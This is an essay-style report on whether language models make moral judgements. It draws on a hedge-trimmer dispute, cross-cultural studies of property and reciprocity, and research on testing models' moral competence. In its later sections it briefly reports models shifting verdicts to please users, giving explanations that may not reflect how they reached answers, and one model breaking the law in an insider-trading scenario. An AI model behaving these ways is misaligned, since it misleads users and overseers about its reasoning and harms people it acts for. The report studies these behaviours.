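# Moral judgement in language models, and what reciprocity, property and demonstrated interests would require of a machine decision-maker

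## The question and the concepts it needs

Language models are computer systems that write text, and people now ask them moral and legal questions. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether an answer comes from weighing the case or only resembles what people wrote after weighing similar cases, and the two can read identically. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who would let a machine settle quarrels between people needs a standard for it to follow and a way to check that it does.

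A woman lends her neighbour a hedge trimmer for a weekend. He keeps it for two months, spends £40 on a new blade when the old one wears out, and refuses to return the trimmer until she repays him. They describe the dispute to a language model. According to its answer, the trimmer is hers and he should return it today, he had no right to hold it as security, and she should pay part of the cost of the blade because she gets back a better tool than she lent. Most people would find little to object to in this answer, but what more would it take to call it a judgement?

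A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every piece of text (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing. They compare its predictions with what followed, adjust the numbers to make the right piece a little more probable, and repeat. To write, the model picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and computes again. Its training text includes court reports, advice columns and neighbours' arguments about tools, so a model that predicts that text well will also predict what a sensible person would write about a hedge trimmer.

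In a second round of training, developers have human raters compare answers and train the model towards the kind the raters prefer, or write down principles and train it towards answers that fit them. These methods mostly reward the text the model produces. They do not require the model to reach its answer by weighing who lent what to whom, but they do not rule this out.

This report distinguishes verdicts, judgements and moral talk. A verdict is an output that classifies an act as right, wrong, permitted or owed, whatever process produced it. Tossing a coin with "give it back" written on one side can produce a verdict. A judgement is a verdict that a decision-maker reaches because of the considerations that bear on the case, and that it can apply, defend and revise. Moral talk is the vocabulary people usually use to make, defend and revise judgements, including words like "fair" and "owe".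 An answer can use this vocabulary without giving a verdict, for example by only identifying something to respect on both sides. A loan-approval program's bare "no" can be a verdict even though it contains no moral talk.

The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling imitated moral reasoning from real moral reasoning by looking at outputs. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the research, describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues (2025) that illustrate it. On standard ethical vignettes, language models generally outperformed people without expertise. On new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words, several models did significantly worse than people. The models that the review names from these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even if they do, a tidy vignette like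 the hedge-trimmer story can make moral reasoning much easier by picking out in advance what matters.

### Interests, property and reciprocity

One response to the facsimile problem is to focus less on what goes on inside the decision-maker and specify the steps it should take, so that others can check each one. In one family of proposals, the decision-maker first identifies who has something at stake, then determines who holds the claim, and finally judges whether the dealing is fair to those it affects.

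People have an interest in a thing when they care what happens to it. Since anyone can claim to care, the proposals require a demonstrated interest, shown by spending effort or money, or taking a risk, to get, keep, improve or defend the thing. A passer-by's strong opinions about hedges would not be enough. The woman bought the trimmer and the neighbour put £40 into it, so both have a demonstrated interest in it, though that does not yet settle which of them should win.

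This requires the concept of property. Title to a thing is a recognised claim to control it, which others must respect. One person can hold title while another has possession, as here, where she has title to the trimmer but he has the trimmer itself. Settling title also fixes the baseline, the starting position against which we measure gains, losses and impositions. If the trimmer is hers, his returning it only restores that position, whereas the same act would be a gift if the trimmer were his.

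Once the decision-maker has identified the parties and their claims, it can examine the dealing itself. To test for reciprocity, it checks whether everyone affected agreed, was informed and is covered against loss. The weekend loan meets the agreement condition, but the following two months fail the test because she never agreed to them. The blade is a harder case, because he spent the money without asking her and she still benefits. The parties and their claims have to come first because nobody can say whose agreement a dealing needed without knowing who was affected and who held what.

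Reciprocity has a second, more familiar sense, the disposition to return cooperation and to withhold it from those who defect. This is better called reciprocal conduct. A man who mows his neighbour's lawn because she once lent him a trimmer shows reciprocal conduct without applying any test. The evidence for building on reciprocity concerns this second sense.

### What 256 societies have in common

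The best empirical reason to focus on property and reciprocity, out of everything people moralise about, is that they turn up almost everywhere. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from a theory called morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules are solutions to recurrent problems where people can all gain by cooperating. The theory takes its list of problems from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. One problem is that free riders take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Reciprocity, or helping only those who help in return, makes free riding unprofitable. Another is that fights over a resource harm even the winner. Both sides avoid that harm if they respect property by deferring to whoever had the resource first. The theory adds five more solutions (helping kin, helping one's group, bravery,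 deference to superiors, and fair division of disputed goods) and predicts that people will regard all seven as morally good wherever they arise.

To test this, Curry and colleagues used a stratified random sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. Each society is covered by at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and was studied by at least one trained ethnographer who lived there for more than a year. A search of this material produced 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then went through the 1,426 paragraphs they had marked as relevant. Agreement before discussion was moderate overall, with a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was higher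 for reciprocity (0.66) and property (0.75), and very poor for fair division (0.14). The three then resolved all their differences through discussion.

Of the 962 resulting observations, 961 were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance, though seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk describe respect for property as good. Respect for property appeared in 54 of the 60 societies, more than any other value, and reciprocity appeared in 43.

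Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the work to 256 societies. They compiled a dictionary of words and phrases for each of the seven values ("iou" and "give-and-take" for reciprocity, "birthright" and "prior claim" for property) and counted how often these occurred in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive indexes under ethics. They then used the earlier hand coding to model how well word counts predict a human coder's decision, and applied the model to every society.

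| Method | Societies | Reciprocity | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand coding (Curry and colleagues) | 60 | 72% | 90% |
| Word count, same sample (Alfano and colleagues) | 60 | 88% | 85% |
| Word count, remaining societies | 196 | 69% | 76% |
| Word count, all societies | 256 | 74% | 78% |

The larger study is the weaker one. Its model matched the hand coding about 80% of the time, but mostly because the great majority of paragraphs contain none of the values and the model usually coded those correctly. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.21 for reciprocity and 0.23 for property, and Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates how common the values are. They argue that the true prevalence is about the same in the new societies as in the original 60, since the dictionary words occur at similar rates in both, but the predicted figures for reciprocity differ by 19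 points, which does not fit well with that claim. Counting words also does not distinguish praise from blame. The two studies share an archive and an author, so the second is more an extension of the first than an independent check on it.

The hand-coded result also has weaknesses. The coders' instructions allowed a mere mention of "property rights" to count as evidence that a society considers respect for property good, which must account for some of the near-unanimity. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, points out that missing data is a known weakness of research on coded ethnographies. Here it probably led coders to miss values more than to find false ones, since Curry and colleagues found more of the seven in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. The theory is also one of several. *Separate and unequal*, a January 2026 paper, places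 it alongside Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality up differently, and models based on kinds of relationship.

Still, the basic finding looks solid. Respecting possession and returning favours are very widely held to be good, and outright rejection of either is rare. In spot checks, Alfano and colleagues found Bedouin pride in raiding an enemy's cattle, and one ethnographer's report that the Navajo recognise no moral obligation to reciprocate help, though another reported that every debt must be repaid. The team interprets such cases as one value outweighing another.

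These findings do little to settle who is right in a quarrel. In a statement carried by the World Economic Forum (2019), Curry said that everyone agrees cooperating "is the right thing to do", but that agreement is only a fact about what people believe. It also guarantees little about how people treat one another, since Curry and colleagues list "each other" among the things that people in these societies could own, and their category of reciprocity covers revenge as well as favours. In reply to critics, they argue that cooperation is an objective matter, because some practices promote it and others do not, whether anyone likes it or not. They may be right, but concluding that "he ought to return the trimmer" requires the further premise that promoting cooperation is what makes an act right, and no count of societies can establish that premise.

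Disputes tend to arise when values conflict, and the 2019 study could not measure how societies resolve these conflicts. The researchers' impression was that societies share the values but rank them differently. In a published comment on the paper, the philosopher David Wong doubted that any framework gives a single correct answer to every serious conflict. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented, cited an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought a proportional split fairer, while the other preferred equal shares. In the hedge-trimmer case, respect for property favours the woman and repaying a benefit favours the neighbour, and the ethnographic record does not show how to weigh one against the other.

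The studies also match the three-step standard only partly. None of the seven values corresponds to demonstrated interests, and the researchers counted reciprocal conduct as reciprocity, which is very different from checking for consent, information and cover against loss. The findings do give a modest reason to build on property and reciprocity. People almost anywhere are likely to recognise an appeal to prior possession or to an unpaid debt, so they will at least understand a decision-maker that reasons in those terms.

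### Where the combination comes from

Each part of the standard has older and better-known versions. In the seventeenth century, John Locke derived property from labour, and in the eighteenth, David Hume derived it from a convention of leaving people in stable possession of what they have. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard based a political theory on self-ownership and voluntary exchange. The philosopher David Gauthier treated morality as the bargain that rational people would strike with one another. Economists who work with revealed preference infer what people want from what they choose among the alternatives they can afford. These theories are more rivals to the three-step standard than sources for it, and they disagree with it on almost every point.

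The phrase "demonstrated interests", and its pairing with reciprocity, come from Curt Doolittle's Natural Law Institute, a small body outside academic philosophy. It has no connection with the University of Notre Dame's mid-century institute of the same name, which promoted natural law among American lawyers (Wieboldt, *Natural Law and the Study of “Conservative” Constitutionalism*). Doolittle himself makes the link to language models in *Doolittle's Position on Ending “Terrible” LLM Code using Runcible*, which presents software that tests a model's outputs for reciprocity, among other things.

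The institute places itself on the political right. In *Propertarianism*, Štěpán writes as a senior fellow who specialises in bringing ideas from "the rest of the internet right" into its work. The institute used to call itself the Propertarian Institute, and much of his essay argues that it is not libertarian. Libertarians consider violence illegitimate except in self-defence, whereas Štěpán treats the capacity for violence as a form of capital and holds that a claim of ownership means nothing unless backed by force. He argues that private property depends on a shared order that men maintain and defend together, and that women "typically aren't inclined" to respect or enforce property norms of their own accord. He counts some privatisation of common goods as theft, objects to global monopolies and to mass movements of capital and migrants, and holds that citizens have duties to family, community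 and nation that they can escape only by leaving the country.

Many readers will reject some or all of Štěpán's politics, but the three steps for settling a quarrel, such as the one over a hedge trimmer, should still be tested on their merits, against the rival versions and against evidence. His politics does affect the steps at some points. He exempts duties to family, community and nation from the requirement that dealings be voluntary, and he counts harm to outsiders only when they fall under the same system of law. Someone who accepted the procedure but rejected both limits would get different verdicts from it.

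## What would make a verdict a judgement

A machine could consider interests, property and reciprocity in the right order and still reach a verdict without making a judgement. To judge, it would also have to reach the verdict because of the considerations that bear on the case, and most of the philosophical dispute is about what that "because" requires. Many of the proposed criteria come from work on moral agency, the capacity to act rightly or wrongly in one's own right, and a machine may not need to meet all of them to settle a quarrel about a hedge trimmer.

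### Sensitivity to reasons

If the woman had told her neighbour, after the weekend, that he could keep the trimmer until autumn, the verdict that he must return it today should change. If the only difference were that the trimmer was orange, the verdict should stay the same. A decision-maker that responds correctly to both kinds of change, over a wide range of facts, is sensitive to reasons. Judgement requires this sensitivity because a verdict that would have been the same whatever the facts were is not based on the facts.

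In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Semler (2025) divides the capacity for moral judgement into three parts. A decision-maker has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an act, and be able to change its decision accordingly. For instance, someone dividing money between two people should divide it differently on learning that one had stolen from the other. Semler adds that the decision-maker must notice these features without being prompted. A chatbot might correctly label promise-breaking "moral" and a left-handed handshake "conventional" when asked, yet overlook a broken promise in the middle of a conversation about something else.

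The trouble with this criterion is that very simple machines meet it to a small extent. A robot vacuum cleaner steers round people, but it steers round chairs too. MedEthEx, an early program for medical dilemmas, weighed three duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good), but only when someone entered how far each was at stake. In broader tests, the vacuum cleaner fails when people and furniture call for different treatment, and MedEthEx fails when anything besides its three duties matters. The criterion therefore rules out such machines mainly when the tests are broad, and a tester who varies only the obvious facts learns little.

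Some philosophers doubt that any machine could have enough breadth. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argued this about autonomous weapons. They hold that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce it to a complete list of principles, and that people cannot. For the second premise they rely partly on John McDowell, who thought that however subtle the rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong. John Danaher criticises their argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), mainly by disputing the first premise. He replies that a machine learning system can find its own patterns in a large set of example cases, so nobody has to write out the principles.

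Language models have made that reply stronger than it was in 2015. But if McDowell is right, no list of test cases is complete either, and passing many of them is evidence of sensitivity but not proof.

Most adults roughly meet the criterion, although they are insensitive to moral considerations while asleep, as Semler points out, and only imperfectly sensitive to them when awake. We call it favouritism when a man sides with whichever neighbour he likes better, so the criterion fits how people already assess one another.

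### Acting for the right reasons

A verdict can follow the right facts for a bad reason. Semler imagines a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason is not a moral one. Purves and colleagues base a further objection to autonomous weapons on this difference between moral and other reasons. They accept that a machine might identify targets better and react faster than a soldier, but it would still not act on moral reasons. They read just war theory, the body of thought about when and how people may fight, as requiring combatants to do so. They think this objection always counts against using such weapons, though other considerations can outweigh it.

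To meet this criterion, a language model would have to reach its verdict because the trimmer belongs to the woman, not because it predicts that the person asking will approve. Semler doubts that current models do this, because developers train them towards answers that human raters prefer. She argues that ChatGPT would give sexist answers if the raters had preferred them. Its answers therefore follow human preferences, and fit moral reasons only as far as those preferences do.

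This proves less than it seems to, because how someone acquired a disposition does not establish what it responds to now. A man might well have grown up telling sexist jokes if his parents had laughed at them, but if they disapproved, it does not follow that he now refrains only to please them. Semler anticipates the comparison with children. She grants that they may begin by learning from praise and scolding, but they go on to reflect on moral principles and criticise them, and she sees no sign that pattern recognition and human ratings can give a machine that ability. She may be right, but her claim is about what happens inside the model, which the training method alone does not settle.

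Of all the criteria, this one probably disqualifies the most human verdicts. The neighbour may have kept the trimmer because he wanted it and only thought of the unpaid £40 afterwards. People often rationalise like this, usually without noticing, and the reasons they give sound much like sincere ones. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this point against Purves and colleagues. It argues that real soldiers do not reliably act for the right reasons, and that weapons that cannot act for a wrong reason are preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. Danaher makes a similar argument by comparing an imaginary soldier of sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine without moral judgement that does so 5% of the time.

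Both arguments are about whom to send into battle, and neither settles who is judging. A soldier who fires out of hatred one day can hold his fire the next because the man in front of him has surrendered. He is able to judge but does not always do so. The consistent conclusion is that many human verdicts are not judgements, even though the people who give them are able to judge.

### Grasping moral concepts

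Critics often say that language models only match patterns, using "owe" and "fair" where people would without understanding either word. Imitation cannot be the whole problem, since children also learn "fair" by hearing others use it. The complaint is stronger when it focuses on understanding, because someone with a moral rulebook could weigh every consideration correctly and understand none of it, much as people assemble furniture from instructions without knowing why the steps come in that order.

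For Semler, having a moral concept only requires using it appropriately, for instance by telling moral rules from mere conventions. She accepts that language models can draw that distinction from statistical patterns. She takes a higher standard for moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer the conclusion from the reasons, and the reasons from the conclusion, and can do both in a similar but not identical case.

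Suppose a garage repairs a car and refuses to return it until the owner pays. This looks like the neighbour keeping the trimmer until he gets his £40, but the car's owner asked for the repair, and many legal systems let the garage hold the car until it is paid. A decision-maker that understood the trimmer verdict would see why this difference matters. A language model's training data probably includes cases like the garage's, so a serious test would need a case that nobody has written up.

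Semler concludes that the models she examined only appeared to have these abilities and fell short most clearly on unfamiliar cases. Her evidence ends in 2024, and newer systems do much better on the multiplication and logic puzzles that make up part of it, so her criterion holds up better than her findings about particular models.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whose work Semler discusses, objects that Hills confuses understanding with the ability to put it into words. A person can see immediately that keeping the trimmer would be shabby without being able to explain why. Semler replies that the objection does not help language models, because they have no reliable access to the features that make acts wrong. It does help people, since a lot of sound human judgement would not qualify if judging required a good explanation. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor ask for even more, an embodied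 grasp of the whole "fabric of moral life". Semler doubts that most people have it, since even philosophers struggle to hold fully coherent ethical views.

A more modest requirement still holds, that a decision-maker be able to apply a concept to new cases, whether or not it can explain why the concept applies. Most adults can do this, and they can often judge cases correctly without being able to explain their judgements. A language model could easily have the opposite problem and explain a concept that it cannot apply, so a fluent explanation is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

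### Feeling

Philosophers of mind sometimes imagine a zombie, a creature physically identical to a human being but without experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies the idea to ethics. Her moral zombie gives to charity, respects rights, and sometimes insults or betrays people, but it never feels pain, pleasure, empathy or guilt. She accepts that we can conceive of such a creature but argues that we cannot coherently think of it, or of an algorithm, as a moral agent.

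Véliz argues that a moral reason has to matter to whoever acts on it. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel, she argues, so what we call its values are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She writes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and concludes that they cannot act for moral reasons. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason when it moves. Her argument relies on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* likewise describes moral judgements as the point "where thought becomes practical", which suggests that a judgement should give whoever makes it some motivation to act on it.

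A machine would therefore have to be sentient, meaning able to feel at least pleasure and pain. Véliz thinks it would probably need a body like ours.

Semler, whose thesis Véliz and Hills supervised, spends a chapter arguing against any such requirement. She says that people apply their concept of pain to others from the outside, and that a man can understand the moral significance of what a woman faces at work without having faced it himself. Véliz answers such examples by saying that some acquaintance with pain is enough for someone who has never given birth to sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler replies that such acquaintance helps less than it seems to, since people who have felt only ordinary sadness do not know what depression is like. She also points out that feelings can mislead. And she argues that if we learned an adult had made a series of flexible, fitting moral decisions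 without the influence of feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

The last argument seems to deserve the most weight, because it separates responding to a reason from feeling its force. The others leave a gap. Semler's examples involve people who have felt something, so they show that one can do without the matching experience, but not that one can do without any experience. Véliz also defends her view on practical grounds, arguing that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who build and deploy them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful with the label, but it isn't evidence about what algorithms can do.

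Requiring a judge to be sentient excludes no ordinary person, but requiring her to feel something when she reaches each verdict would exclude many ordinary verdicts. A magistrate hearing her fortieth parking appeal of the day may feel nothing and still decide it well.

### Standing by what one says

The American philosopher Robert Brandom treats conversation as a practice in which speakers keep track of what each of them has committed to by speaking. He calls this deontic scorekeeping, "deontic" meaning to do with duties. *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, a blog post that Milco presents as a set of half-formed thoughts, explains that our assertions and actions commit us, and that other people can always ask whether the latest one fits with the rest.

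According to the verdict on the hedge trimmer, the woman should pay part of the cost of the blade because she gets back a better tool than she lent. Anyone who gives that reason is also committed to what it implies in other cases. If the blade fitted badly and made the tool worse, she would owe nothing. If the neighbour had fitted a £400 motor, the woman would apparently owe far more, which seems wrong because she never asked for one. A decision-maker that stands by its assertions has to accept this result, revise the reason (perhaps by limiting it to parts that needed replacing anyway) or withdraw the verdict.

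Milco describes three ways a person might drop out of this practice. They might refuse to treat any assertion as binding, lack an identity stable enough to bind, or forget each commitment as soon as they make it. Milco thinks language models are most like the person with no stable identity, who keeps insisting on being consistent but cannot manage it. He compares them with early image generators, which drew convincing fingers but too many of them. Milco uses the term "commitment laundering" for what happens when people pass on a model's text without checking it, and claims that nobody is committed to begin to circulate as if somebody were.

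Developers could fix the forgetting and much of the inconsistency by giving a system a record of its past verdicts and having it check new ones against them. An organisation can also stand behind a machine's verdicts, as a court stands behind the ruling of a judge who has since retired. A defender of Milco would answer that the organisation then has the commitments and the machine only keeps the records. Whether a machine could itself be bound depends on whether it can be accountable, which takes more than consistency.

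People often contradict themselves and forget what they said last month, so hardly anyone would qualify if consistency were required. But ordinary people do meet the part of the criterion that requires being open to challenge. Someone can remind the neighbour that he took the opposite view when a friend failed to return a ladder he had lent, and he then has to explain the difference or back down.

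### Whether behaviour is enough

On a functional view, the right kind of behaviour is enough. The view is attractive because nobody directly observes other people's inner states either. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) gave one of its best-known versions. By Semler's account, they count something as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without a prompt from outside, and adapts, provided we describe it at a suitable level of detail. Véliz adds that they separate accountability, which requires only being the source of some good or evil, from responsibility, which also requires the right intentions. But the conditions for agency are so weak that a thermostat that learns a household's habits arguably meets all three, though it makes no judgements. Semler borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's comparison with someone who learns to climb higher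 trees but gets no closer to reaching the moon. She also complains that those who redefine moral agency in this way often fail to explain why the concept needed changing.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks when they imitate one well enough for people to use them in morally important work. His ten criteria are moral concordance (agreement with widely accepted principles), context sensitivity, normative integrity (keeping to a coherent set of values), metaethical awareness, resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility (accepting correction), partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination. Moral competence usually means the ability to reach fitting verdicts on the basis of the relevant considerations, but Brophy redefines it in terms of reliable behaviour.

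This would be a sensible standard for deployment if behaviour in tests predicted behaviour everywhere else. Brophy concedes that a model's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its answer, and proposes judging the stated reasons by whether people find them intelligible and well grounded. That works for a published ruling, which readers can check on its merits whatever the judge was privately thinking, but it works less well for predicting what a model will do. If the woman's ownership produced the verdict about the trimmer, the verdict should stay the same when the neighbour asks, but it may change if expected approval produced it, and the reasons could sound equally good both times. So even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to want evidence from inside the model.

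Semler is a functionalist of a different kind. She thinks it does not matter what a moral agent is made of, and that any criterion for being one must be testable, at least in principle. But she also requires an agent to have beliefs, desires and intentions. She concludes that artificial moral agents are possible but that no existing system is one, because existing systems have no mental states and so do not act intentionally. Even leaving that aside, she thinks they have only minimal moral competence. She also holds that handing moral decisions to such systems is wrong even when their outputs are accurate, because it replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. Brophy disagrees, and considers a system fit to use if it reliably gets the hedge trimmer case right, explains its decisions acceptably and takes correction.

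The criteria also require different kinds of evidence. Testers can assess sensitivity, the use of concepts and consistency from behaviour alone, given enough unfamiliar cases. They can partly test whether a model reaches its verdict for the right reasons by using cases where fairness and approval conflict, but the verdict could still depend on something else that coincides with fairness. To rule that out, researchers would have to find what represents ownership inside the model, alter it, and see whether the verdict changes. Behaviour cannot settle whether a machine feels anything, since a moral zombie would by definition behave exactly as a person does.

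| Evidence needed | Criterion | What a machine would have to show | How people fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Sensitivity to reasons | Verdicts that change with relevant facts and hold steady when irrelevant ones change | Most adults pass, imperfectly |
| Behavioural test | Grasp of moral concepts | Correct use in new cases that differ in ways that matter | Most pass, though many cannot explain their verdicts |
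| Behavioural test | Commitment, as openness to challenge | Accepting what its assertions imply, or repairing or withdrawing them | Most pass, but few are consistent |
| Evidence from inside the model | Acting for the right reasons | That the consideration which makes the verdict right also produces it | Many verdicts fail, though the people giving them can do better |
| No present test | Sentience | That it can feel pleasure and pain | Ordinary people pass, though they reach many verdicts without feeling anything |

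## How language models reach moral verdicts, and what tests show

Researchers infer how a language model reaches a moral verdict mostly from its training and from whether and how its verdicts change when testers alter the case. They would learn more from the model's internal workings, but the main studies of moral competence rely on outputs.

### From training text to verdict

Language models learn their moral vocabulary, and probably most of their moral knowledge, during pretraining, the first round of training, in which they learn to predict text. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, argues that models pick up some deep moral understanding at this stage. He finds this puzzling because the text they learn from contains so much bad moral reasoning.

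Part of the answer is that pretraining does not select for good over bad. Lazar describes a newly pretrained model as a mixture of billions of possible characters, and says later training brings one of them to the front. His lab asked models to choose between pairs of statements and checked whether their choices were consistent with one another. GLM 4.5 Base, which has only been pretrained, scored 10%, while the best fully trained models scored between 70% and 80%. This fits Lazar's description, although a model that hasn't been trained to answer questions might score badly simply because it doesn't answer them properly.

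Developers then use human feedback to favour some answers over others. Raters may prefer the fairer of two replies about the hedge trimmer, but they may also prefer the longer one, or the one that agrees with the user. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, cite earlier work in which models accommodated the user by changing verdicts that should have stayed the same.

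Some developers add a written constitution, a list of principles or a description of the character they want. In constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own draft answers using the principles, and developers train it on the results. When someone later asks about a trimmer, the model usually isn't looking anything up, because this training has already changed its numbers. Lazar credits Anthropic's long document on the character of its Claude models for their relatively flexible handling of awkward requests, and thinks OpenAI's more rule-like guidance makes its models stiffer. He may be right, but outsiders cannot separate the effect of one document from that of everything else in training. When his lab tested how models handle unjust rules, Claude and Google's Gemini both did noticeably better than the rest, and Google has not published how it trains Gemini in this respect.

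Many current models also write out their working before they answer. Each piece of text a model writes becomes input for the next, so the working can change the verdict. Once the model has written that the woman never agreed to the extra two months, a verdict for the neighbour becomes less likely. But the story alone may already make one verdict overwhelmingly likely, and the working will then end in that verdict whatever steps it contains.

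Chance also affects a model's answer, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely piece of text. Libert and colleagues ran seven models through a scenario about illegal insider trading, 300 times at each of 11 temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and in 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature. A single answer from DeepSeek would have been very weak evidence of how it generally behaves.

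### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it names the considerations that produced the verdict. Researchers can test this by deleting or altering a step in the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. They can also add an irrelevant detail to the question and check whether it changes the answer without appearing in the explanation.

Hardly anyone has tested whether a model's moral verdicts are really grounded in the justifications it gives. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate models' moral competence, and found none that investigated this. In 33 of the papers, researchers asked models to justify their verdicts, and in 27 they assessed the quality of the reasoning.

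Testers also have limited access to a model's reasoning. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, grades the reasoning as well as the final answer. For models with published weights, graders see the reasoning text itself. For closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series, they usually see a generated summary, which adds another step where information could be lost.

Two findings together count against the faithfulness of models' stated reasons. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Lazar's lab then used distractors from the same work and found that models identified much the same morally relevant features with or without them. If both results hold for the same model, something besides the features it lists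 must also affect its verdict. The results come from separate studies, possibly of different models, so this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if listing considerations and reaching a verdict were partly separate processes.

### Three problems for anyone designing a test

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* in February 2026 for testing moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news outlet, describes it with comments from co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. The roadmap names three problems.

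The facsimile problem is severe for language models because they have read the standard test questions and commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions, which are new to the model and designed to make a plausible guess wrong. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Few people have probably written about such a family, and the closest familiar material, on incest, would presumably mislead a model that relied on similarity to text it had read.

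Another difficulty in testing is "moral multidimensionality". Whether an act is wrong depends on many interacting features, while other features never matter. Testers can address this by writing questions with parts they can swap. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's verdict should change when the party is added but not when the day changes. Adversarial questions mostly catch incompetence, whereas a long run of correct responses to swaps like these gives some positive evidence of competence. Testers should vary the format too. Haas and colleagues mention a case where models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open-ended reply.

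The third problem is pluralism, which published accounts describe differently. According to UAB Reporter, people's morality varies across domains and cultures, so tests may have to vary too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as a model's ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. Both difficulties are real, and they conflict. A model that can argue as a Confucian or a Kantian on request is more useful where people's moral views differ, but that ability makes it harder to tell what it will do when nobody specifies a perspective.

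Pluralism also undermines the usual way of scoring models' moral verdicts. In 52 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, researchers compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often the majority view of paid volunteers. A model trained to please raters ought to do well on such a test, and it can do so even if it doesn't distinguish contested issues from settled ones. Giuseppe Russo and colleagues found a similar problem in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025). Models matched people's judgements on real dilemmas where most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. People are most likely to want outside help with these contested dilemmas.

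May told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems have moral competence, though future ones might.

### Finding the facts that matter

Most tests of moral judgement don't require models to work out which facts matter or whether they need more. Of the 69 surveyed papers, 66 used a fixed set of cases. Snoswell and colleagues counted only one that gave models a raw stream of information and required them to extract what mattered. Only three tested whether models could tell that they needed to know more. The team complains that 99% of the work is already done when a model is given a ready-made case.

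In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments that support this complaint. They divided moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, explaining why they matter, drawing a conclusion, and naming further information that would help. Six models (Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and members of the public did all five tasks for 12 vignettes from published research. Then 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and four did significantly better at identifying relevant features.

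The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Professional philosophers also answered, and 586 new assessors compared the answers. This time no model beat the public at identifying relevant features, and three did significantly worse. Two of those three also did worse at weighting the features. The models matched the public at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, and the philosophers matched the public on every task.

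The reversal is real but modest. From the published estimates, GPT-4o had about a 58% chance of beating the public's answer on features in the first experiment, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about a 41% chance in the second. The comparison also favoured the people, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human answers to each story but took each model's first answer.

The Lazar lab's test with added distractors was a larger successor to this work. It used 1,000 cases, selected from over 4,000 computer-generated ones, and compared the features each model identified with and without the distractors. Capable models barely changed their answers, while a very small one did much worse. Lazar concludes that moral sensitivity to written cases "basically seems solved", though he allows that the test may be too easy.

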